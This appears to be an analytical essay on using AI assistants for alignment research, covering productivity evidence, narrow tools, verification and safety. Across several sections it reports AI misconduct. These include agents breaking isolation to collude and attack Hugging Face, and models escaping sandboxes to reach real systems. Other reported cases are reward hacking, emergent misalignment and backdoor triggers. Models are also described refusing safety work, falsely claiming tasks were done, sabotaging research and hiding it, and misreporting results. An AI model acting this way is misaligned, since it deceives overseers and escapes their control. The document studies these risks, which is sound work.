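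Epoch has since turned this into a regular test. Staff give models tasks from their own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average in October.

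One of those tasks was a pilot experiment, similar to the small evaluations that alignment researchers run every week. GPT-6 Astra ran it without help but set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled a careless reader.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar behaviour when agents had six days and no reliable score.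 The weakness does not extend to all expert work, since two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

METR's November tests had a similar result on work even closer to alignment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety researchers' work, and conceptual alignment research consists mostly of judging arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last.

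Expert grading is slow and expensive, which keeps samples small, and experts may mark down an approach because they would have taken a different one. The percentage of criteria met is also a poor measure of time saved. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that models may be meeting the easier criteria, and that a person still has to find and fix each mistake in a result that meets 65% of them. On a task that would have taken the person ten hours alone, the tool is very useful if this work takes three hours, but worse than no tool if it takes 12.

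This kind of test puts autonomous agents at a disadvantage because nobody corrects an early mistake before it ruins the rest of the work. A tool that a person steers, such as Loom, would do better because the person would discard bad passages before grading. A fair comparison would have to count that person's time.

### What people say about their own gains

Asking people whether a tool helped them is the easiest method and can be used for any tool and any kind of work, but its record is poor. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even after finishing the tasks.

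The wording of the question matters too. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, and asked how much more value they created with AI. METR distinguishes this from speed, which compares how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken too long by hand to be worth building, so the time saved would overstate the value added.

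A person could honestly report two very different gains from using AI, one in speed and one in value. Suppose someone spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and the other ten on AI-assisted jobs that would have taken 100 hours by hand. They did 130 hours of work in 40, so they worked 3.25 times as fast. But if they would otherwise have skipped those jobs and spent the ten hours on something almost as useful, they created only slightly more value.

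Self-reports are likely to favour tools that people use all day and enjoy, which are usually general assistants. They would hardly reflect the value of a specialised auditing tool that prevents one serious mistake a year. The informal poll of Anthropic's alignment managers asked how many of their staff they would trade for their AI tools, which is somewhat better than asking directly about speed, but the trade was only hypothetical.

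### How laboratories measure their own acceleration

AI companies have much better data, including records of who wrote each piece of code, but they can't compare themselves with an identical company that doesn't use AI. Anthropic's published figures differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old and no longer than it needs to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In the example of the ten-week project, a team that coded ten times faster but kept doing the same kind of project would finish 1.6 times as many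 projects, and so produce only 1.6 times as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the team is doing far more research or that each project now uses far more code, and it is impossible to tell which from the amount of code alone.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised.

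The news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

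More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it reached full autonomy. These levels come from a scale by Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's own version, described in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, people rate more than 60 research tasks.

Having Claude rate Claude's work is a weakness, especially since Epoch found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work. Written records may also miss work that leaves little trace, such as time spent deciding which experiment to drop. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies a modest gain in speed. If the work Claude led had once taken 26% of researchers' time, and supervising it now took none, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

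The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic took difficult points from real research sessions and compared Claude's proposed next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This test comes closer than any measure of code output to capturing the skill alignment teams need most, choosing what to do next, but its results are hard to convert into time saved.

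### Why the estimates of overall progress disagree

Companies care most about whether AI speeds up the whole field. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. In November, METR published an outside assessment based on unusually deep access to the company. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

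These two statements can both be true, because METR compared the present with the past and Anthropic compared it with an imagined present without AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.4 times as fast as before, because of other factors such as more computing power. AI has therefore made progress 2/1.4, or about 1.4, times as fast as it would be without AI.

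METR's estimate also relied on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed. Outsiders have little chance of settling this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

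Anthropic's 26% figure measures who does the work, not how fast capabilities advance, so it cannot settle the question either. Assistants can produce more code and experiments while a lack of computing power or good decisions still holds back progress.

Researchers disagree about how much gains in workers' productivity speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that its employees were about four times as productive with its Mythos model, and that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputes both claims. Its author guesses that making employees work about five times faster would be enough to double progress, and understands a model from the AI Futures Project to put the figure at around eight. A survey result of "four times" could therefore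 mean that progress has barely changed or that it has nearly doubled.

None of these estimates is for alignment research alone. Anthropic points out that safety research often needs much less computing power than training a leading model. A shortage of chips should therefore slow it less, and the same gain in labour might speed it up more. But more of it depends on judgement, where models score lowest in the graded tests.

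### Evidence from alignment researchers

There is little evidence about alignment researchers specifically. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Jacques Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed them about their tools and working habits to find out what would be worth building. Their answers about what they used and wanted are a poor guide to what would make them more productive. Anthropic's poll of managers is more recent but informal. METR's 2026 survey included many kinds of researchers and did not single out those working on alignment.

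*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer benchmark that does include alignment, as one of 11 domains alongside chip design, law and others. The benchmark has 206 tasks, an average of about 19 per domain. It compares general models with one another, so it can help a team choose between two assistants but not decide whether to build a specialised tool.

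No published trial has compared a narrow tool with a general assistant on alignment work. The closest experiments cover single steps of that work. OpenAI compared how well CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT models find bugs, and AuditBench compared auditing tools used by an agent. Neither measured whether a researcher finished a project better or sooner.

Researchers could do the same fixed audit or replication with either a general agent alone or the agent plus a specialised tool, and experts who did not know which they had used could grade the results. Both groups would have AI, which would avoid the problem that undermined METR's second trial, where developers refused to join because they might have to work without it. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough people. METR's ten returning developers gave a confidence interval 47 percentage points wide, and few alignment teams could spare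 even ten people. A trial of that size could detect a doubling of speed but would probably miss a 10% saving in time.

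## Whether a narrower system is a safer one

A trial can show how much time an assistant saves without showing whether it is safe to rely on. Supporters of narrower systems expect them to be safer, but their reasons depend on what "narrow" means. A system with fewer abilities can do less damage. A system trained for a single job should have less tendency to do anything else. A system with access to few files and networks has fewer ways to cause harm. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

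### The gap between useful and dangerous

OpenAI's 2022 plan depends on a system being able to do a large share of alignment research before it is capable enough to be dangerous if misaligned. A laboratory with a system at that stage can get the research done and survive a mistake about the system's goals. But OpenAI acknowledged that a system might become dangerous before it becomes useful.

Pessimists argue that nobody knows how to give any AI system, weak or strong, a specific goal. If researchers learned to do it reliably for a weak system, they would understand minds so well that the method would probably work on a superintelligence too. Some pessimists also think that any system able to make real progress on alignment would be competent enough to cause a catastrophe.

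The usual reply is that a research assistant has to meet a much lower standard. It needs to pursue its developers' aims while they rely on it, including on work they cannot check well, and it must not scheme, which means pretending to be aligned while working towards something else. It does not need to share all human values, or to keep sharing them no matter how long it reflects. Its first job would be to align systems somewhat more capable than the top human experts, and its successors would align far more capable ones.

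This lower standard seems the right one for an assistant, and it makes a gap more plausible. However, it still requires ruling out scheming, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem because a scheming system would behave well in any test it recognised. Some researchers therefore rely on AI control, restricting and monitoring a system so closely that it can safely do useful work even if it is scheming. They tend to worry less about getting such systems to help than about the research itself, because it is very difficult and the best current ideas are not very good.

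The two levels would be easier to separate if developers could make a system good at alignment research and poor at everything dangerous. This is hard because much of alignment research is programming, and good programmers already have many of the skills of a good hacker. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity, and therefore "more capable at working around restrictions".

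Some other dangerous abilities may be easier to remove. Anthropic has studied a way to pretrain a model so that knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses sits in separate modules that an operator can switch off. Alignment researchers seldom need to know how to grow a virus, so a model without that knowledge would be nearly as useful to them. It would be much harder to remove the ability to exploit a flaw in a program while keeping the ability to find one.

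### Why weaker models stay useful

A laboratory can also limit an assistant's abilities by using an older model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* (2025) that such models will remain useful after much stronger ones exist, because developers may be confident that the weaker ones are not scheming. He expected the best of these "trusted models" to become a lot more capable than the models of 2025, but thought it plausible that they would not, especially if AI advanced quickly.

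The obvious use of a trusted model is to monitor a stronger one, but researchers can also experiment on it. Suppose a team tests whether an auditing tool can tell a misaligned model from a normal one by planting a bad behaviour in one of two copies of a model. If the original was already misaligned, both copies are misaligned and the team has no normal model for comparison. Starting from a trusted model avoids this problem. Researchers could also measure how an ability grows with size across several trusted models, then check whether a stronger model falls well below the trend, which might mean it is deliberately underperforming.

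Greenblatt also argues that once AI does most of the research labour, computing power for experiments may become the main limit, which makes small models attractive. In his example, an experiment takes a million forward passes (single runs of the model on an input), while the AI researcher needs only 1,000 to set it up. Using ten times as much labour would be worthwhile if it produced an equally valuable result with a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power. The total, counted in passes of the large model, would fall from 1,001,000 to 20,000. Greenblatt admits that small experiments will not recover all the value of large ones.

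These arguments support using weak models as monitors and experimental subjects. They are much less relevant to who should choose and interpret the experiments, which even the strongest models have done badly. One reader asked about a compromise: a larger model restricted to a single task, so that people would have to trust it over a much smaller range of behaviour. That would depend on whether training a model for one task actually restricts its behaviour.

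### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that a narrower system may not be safer comes from Jan Betley and colleagues' 2025 paper "Emergent Misalignment". They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

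Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. So the effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. On unrelated questions, this model misbehaved when the trigger was present and almost never without it, so it would have passed an ordinary test.

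Later work fits the persona selection model's explanation that the training changed the character the AI plays. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity in affected models that was associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening the pattern made models misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

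A tool fine-tuned on harmless work is like the models trained on secure code, so emergent misalignment gives no reason to fear a literature-search assistant merely because its training was narrow. A critic that learns from planted bugs should also be fairly safe, since its examples show someone pointing out flaws rather than inserting them. But the result does undermine the hope that a bad habit learned in one narrow job will stay confined to that job.

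Makers of narrow tools also have to be sure that their training data is as harmless as it looks. With reinforcement learning, nobody writes the examples, and a faulty scoring program can accidentally reward cheating. Anthropic researchers studied this in 2025 using real coding environments from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the experimental model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, none of which it had been trained to do. Rewarding the kind of score-gaming seen in the automated researchers might have the same effect if it happened during training.

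Many specialised tools learn from examples written by a general model, so their safety depends partly on that model's alignment, even when every example passes inspection. Anthropic reports that training on reasoning written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even if the reasoning looks aligned.

### What happened when access was wider than intended

OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed a language model with limited internet access and no goals of its own, but by 2026 laboratories were running agents that pursued a task for days. Several incidents that year show what such agents do when the limits on their access fail. Most happened in cybersecurity tests, where the model is told to break into a practice system, so they are an imperfect guide to how an alignment assistant would behave.

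The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate, though each was meant to be isolated from the others. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

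Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They still tried to get a passing score, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Yet Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

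This weakens the 2022 argument that language models are safe because they have no goals of their own. An agent caused a serious attack while pursuing only the score its operators had asked for. METR's evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They studied only one week in July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

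The number of agents matters too. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of starting something like this, the chance that at least one will is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 20,000 chance of taking the first step, the chance that at least one does is 63%. This calculation covers only the first step. Once one agent had set up the main message board, hundreds of others joined it, so the damage grew much faster than it would have with independent agents. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of an automated researcher therefore needs each copy to be far more reliable than a single assistant under one person's supervision.

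An operator can believe for months that an agent's access is narrow when it is not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

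In another case, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did in its cybersecurity tests, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer enables internet access by default.

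Smaller violations also occurred in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

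These incidents make a strong case for narrow access, provided someone checks that it is as narrow as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of the company's recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The review found no case in which a model running inside Anthropic's sandbox tools had broken out to reach forbidden external resources, though models had used various configuration errors. Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries aggressively to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online.

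OpenAI was right that most alignment research doesn't need the open internet. An agent that needs to read earlier work could search a saved collection of papers. But agents still need some shared services, such as a place to get software, and OpenAI's agents found one another through such a service. Wen and colleagues deliberately gave their nine automated researchers a forum, so people at least knew where to look.

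### Teams of agents

Dividing a project among several agents with limited roles may not make a system safer. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether teams behave at least as ethically as their members. They used 12 tasks in two settings, a consultancy that solved business problems and a team that developed software. In both, teams of aligned models produced solutions that were more useful but also more misaligned than those of a single aligned model.

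One possible reason is that no member of a team sees the whole job. An agent that would object to a complete plan may accept each small part of it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group can lack safety properties that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor or willing to accept correction. A group can also have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone.

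Shen and colleagues studied business tasks, so their result may not carry over to research. But the reasoning applies to specialised tools joined by a scaffold as well as to a team of general agents. Testing a critic, a literature-search tool and an auditor separately does not test the system they form when connected.

### Refusing and sabotaging safety research

A sandbox does not stop an assistant from spoiling the research it is there to do. Alignment research gives a model unusual reasons to object, because it often aims to change how models behave, sometimes including the model doing the work. The AI Security Institute tested for this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), using an extended version of Petri to simulate a research assistant working inside Anthropic.

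The scenarios varied in four ways:

- The purpose of the research was either relevant to safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or general, such as improving its mathematics.
- The job could be writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor.
- The model under study was either the assistant itself or a different one.
- The assistant worked either alone or with a user.

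In each scenario, doing the job badly would generally leave the model under study closer to the assistant's own values. The team tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage by any of them. A judge model flagged a small share of the transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. In most, the assistant had made a poor choice for a sensible reason.

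Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined safety-related work, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seldom did. The reasons given for refusing sometimes included claims that self-preservation was legitimate in certain circumstances, or that models should be free to report wrongdoing. Another reason was that a model should not help train itself without proper human oversight, which is a reasonable position. The purpose of the research affected the refusal rate far more than whether the assistant was the model under study.

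When working alone, both models often signalled that a task was finished without attempting it, though they sometimes did the work after a few automatic reminders. A refusal is safer than sabotage because the researcher can see it, but only if somebody reads the assistant's output instead of just counting completed tasks.

A general model may refuse even a narrow task because of the task's purpose. Souly and colleagues also saw this in their own work. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to format some text describing their scenarios, and it refused because the research involved deception. Another researcher persuaded it to work on a different project by writing a list of answers to its likely objections, but the early Opus 4.5 refused even with the list.

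The main weakness of the study is that the models might have behaved well because they suspected a test. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason before answering. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Models could barely distinguish ordinary coding sessions in the simulated environment from real ones, but they could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, largely because the stakes were so high. The tests would also have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping notice.

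*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a later study, did find sabotage. In its scenario, an agent had spent two months as the main researcher on a fictional alignment project, which was about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent could read the team's messages, including its own earlier objections that this might harm the model's welfare, and it learned that the project leader had overruled those objections. The study ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. The table shows how often a model interfered with the work without permission.

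| Model | Hid the interference | Told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

The models interfered in 100 of the 240 runs but concealed it in only 12, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 11 of those. In one of its runs, Gemini reported that the training had finished successfully and admitted its interference only when the project leader asked direct questions. Without those questions, the team would have drawn conclusions from an experiment that never took place.

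Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a ranking. They searched for a scenario that produced bad behaviour, and refined it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. Gemini's output also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model's, though it hid its interference about as often in those runs (seven of 12) as in the others (four of eight). Even zero cases in 20 runs is only mildly reassuring, because by the method the team used for its error bars, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

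The two studies are compatible, because they used different models and the later scenario gave the agent a much stronger grievance. They suggest that leading models rarely sabotage safety research covertly, but many will override their instructions when given a strong enough grievance. Anthropic has also found that simple monitors can miss deliberately poor research.

Narrow tools have a safety advantage, though it comes from how little information they receive. The agent in the later study had access to the project's history through two months of messages. A code critic that receives one program at a time has no such history to object to and little opportunity to interfere with anything else. However, Lynch and colleagues also describe an agent that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards, and labelling transcripts is among the narrowest research tasks. Base models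 avoid the assistant's habit of refusing, but they may write as a malign author would.

### Which tools speed up AI in general

A tool that does exactly what its users ask can still make the world less safe if it speeds up AI progress more than alignment. Leike accepted that an alignment assistant would usually help with ordinary machine learning too. Kees and janus objected that making assistants better agents would also help to build dangerous agents.

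Charlie Steiner extended the worry to much simpler tools. In *Take 2*, he says he had long thought people would work out alignment faster on their own, but came to see that literature search, coding assistants and better autocomplete could transform intellectual work. But other people want these tools too, and advancing the state of the art means everyone gets them sooner, even if the makers keep their model private. Steiner expected the tools to help engineering more than philosophy, so everything would happen faster and be harder to react to.

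Suppose alignment researchers need ten years to finish their work, and dangerous AI will arrive in eight. If a tool doubles the speed of both, alignment will take five years and dangerous AI will arrive in four, so alignment still finishes too late and society has half as long to prepare. For alignment to finish in time, its speedup must be at least 1.25 times that of AI development. A tool that made alignment 1.5 times as fast and AI development 1.2 times as fast would only just achieve this, with both taking about 6.7 years.

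How much a team should worry about capability spillover depends on what would happen without its work. An alignment group that writes a scaffold for a commercial coding agent adds almost nothing, because many such scaffolds are already on the market. But a leading company that trains a better automated researcher adds a lot, because it can immediately use the same agent to develop its next model. General agents therefore carry the greatest risk of spillover when someone has to improve them for alignment research, and much less when researchers use agents already on sale.

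Single-purpose tools vary just as widely. OpenAI's work on code critics began as an aid to human oversight, but it led to a reviewer that OpenAI's developers now use in everyday engineering, so it also speeds up AI development. A program that finds papers is equally useful for alignment research and AI development. Loom helps anyone exploring ideas with a base model, but a person has to be involved at every branch, which limits how much it can speed up research.

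Auditing tools probably contribute least to general capabilities, because they produce information about how a model misbehaves. Finding a hidden loyalty with an introspection adapter, for example, does little to make the next model more capable. But the findings can be useful beyond safety. Anthropic found faulty training data with the help of a natural language autoencoder, and that discovery could also improve a commercial product.

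## Whether people can check what the tools produce

An assistant can be well behaved and still produce research that is wrong. OpenAI argued in 2022 that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, so a model could generate many proposals and people could keep the good ones. Much other work is also easier to check than to do. For example, a sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. But people can still misjudge work that is easier to judge than to produce, and even a low error rate matters when most of what they read is bad.

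Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of an assistant's ideas are sound, and that reviewers pass 90% of the sound ideas and 5% of the unsound ones. The share of approved ideas that are sound is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.05}\approx15\%$$

Of 10,000 ideas, the reviewers would approve 90 sound ones and 495 unsound ones. Their work is valuable, since an approved idea is about 15 times more likely to be sound than one picked at random. But most approved ideas are still unsound, and generating more ideas does not change that proportion. Given a million ideas, the reviewers would approve 9,000 sound ones and 49,500 unsound ones, so about 15% of the approved ideas would be sound in either case.

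Rejecting more unsound ideas would help far more than recognising more sound ones. If the reviewers passed only 0.5% of unsound ideas, about 65% of the ideas they approved would be sound. If they instead passed every sound idea, the share would rise only to 17%. If the model became better at convincing reviewers, as early critics of OpenAI's plan feared, and the reviewers passed 20% of unsound ideas, only 4% of approved ideas would be sound.

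How much mistaken approvals matter depends on how the approved items are used. If an agent can test each approved idea in an afternoon, finding 90 good ones among 585 is an excellent result. But a laboratory could not rely on approved arguments that a new model is safe to release if so few of them were good.

### What experiment and proof can settle

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research tries to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users, and anyone can see whether the number has improved. The automated researchers' successes on benchmarked failures came from this kind of research.

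Much alignment research is more like ordinary science. Reviewers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the results, but they can test the explanation by deriving a new prediction from it and running another experiment. Carlsmith puts mathematics in the same category because people have a good record of checking proofs.

The rest is conceptual research, which reviewers can judge only by thinking about the argument and debating it, because no experiment or proof is available. Examples include attempts to define agency, descriptions of dangers that nobody can test yet, and overall plans for making AI safe. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that astronomers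 could test.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about checking empirical work than work in philosophy, futurism or politics, because disagreements in those fields are widespread and hard to resolve. Empirical alignment research has an advantage over biology, since researchers can alter any part of a model and repeat an experiment as fast as a computer can run it. Other teams quickly found the weakness in inoculation prompting, which somewhat supports this view.

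A theorem prover could confirm that a system satisfies a mathematical definition of honesty, but not that the definition captures what people mean by the word. Carlsmith counts judging whether the definition fits as conceptual work, and thinks much of the value of current formal work lies in such judgements.

One critic of the essay argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement too. For example, published estimates of how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters include about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the measurements would not reveal the problem, because each gives the same result again. According to the critic, one team had measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells and assumed that this was the same as reabsorption.

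Carlsmith replied that experiments could test this explanation once somebody had suggested it. The critic agreed that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something. But if the AI says the paper looks fine, people cannot check that nothing is missing. This seems to limit the optimistic view, because a safety assessment depends on the AI being right when it says nothing is missing.

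### How experiments could improve judgement

Carlsmith's main proposal is to automate empirical research first and then use it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he suggested that the work needed to automate conceptual research may not be mainly conceptual.

People can evaluate a piece of work by examining the work or by examining the process that produced it. A detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi believes it partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Researchers trust a colleague's paper partly because they know the colleague was trying to get it right, and they often lack evidence that an AI was.

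Experiments could improve both kinds of evaluation. To test methods for examining the work, researchers could insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments and see whether people find them with AI help. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the model's help. For forecasting, they could build a simulated society, have a model predict its future, and run the simulation to check the prediction.

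Researchers could train a model on the easiest physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well at each level, they have some reason to trust it on problems just beyond their own ability. This evidence is worth little if the model is deliberately misleading its testers, so researchers would need to rule that out by other means.

These experiments are sensible, and a laboratory could start many of them now. Their weakness is that success on planted errors or simulated societies may not carry over to real questions about superintelligence, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Carlsmith accepts that even a safety case for a human-level researcher is partly a conceptual project, but he is cautiously optimistic that building such a researcher will not require major conceptual advances that experiments cannot check.

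### Buying research from an expert

John Wentworth is much more pessimistic. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comic film in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to be like the client, because they won't know what to ask for or what is possible. He thinks training a better expert won't fix this.

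Clients need some expertise to choose a good expert, and people training a language model have the same difficulty. If raters cannot tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense, they cannot reliably reward the expert writing.

In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their manager is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer, even though the answer was not a forecast of how the plan would turn out. Wentworth admits that many people would spot this mistake and expects real ones to be subtler.

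Trial and error does not help a client who cannot tell that anything has gone wrong. Better software could prevent some mistakes, just as aircraft designers stopped pilots from confusing two identical levers by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But those designers knew which mistake they were trying to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises people to learn more about alignment themselves if they hope to delegate it, and even partial knowledge should help.

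One reviewer of the post replied that Wentworth had not properly addressed the principle that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this principle were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. Other readers pointed out that companies delegate skilled work all the time. The reviewer still thought delegation would require small steps, plenty of time to consider each proposal, and protections against deception that nobody yet knows how to build.

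Both sides seem partly right. A manager who can't program can still hire a programmer, because the manager can see whether the product works and customers will complain if it doesn't. A laboratory that asks an AI whether its successor will stay honest once powerful has no such feedback. In the opening example, expertise would lower the share of unsound ideas that get through from 5%, and the reviewer's argument gives no reason to think 5% is low enough.

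### Errors that get past reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues examine what could go wrong even if no AI sabotages the research. In their version of the bootstrapping plan, each step ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys that model.

Some of the work behind this estimate is crisp, and some fuzzy tasks are also easy to check. For example, people reliably recognise buses in pictures, even though nobody can fully specify what makes a picture show a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding what to infer from an indirect measure, such as a test of honesty, about how a model would behave with real power. Another is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

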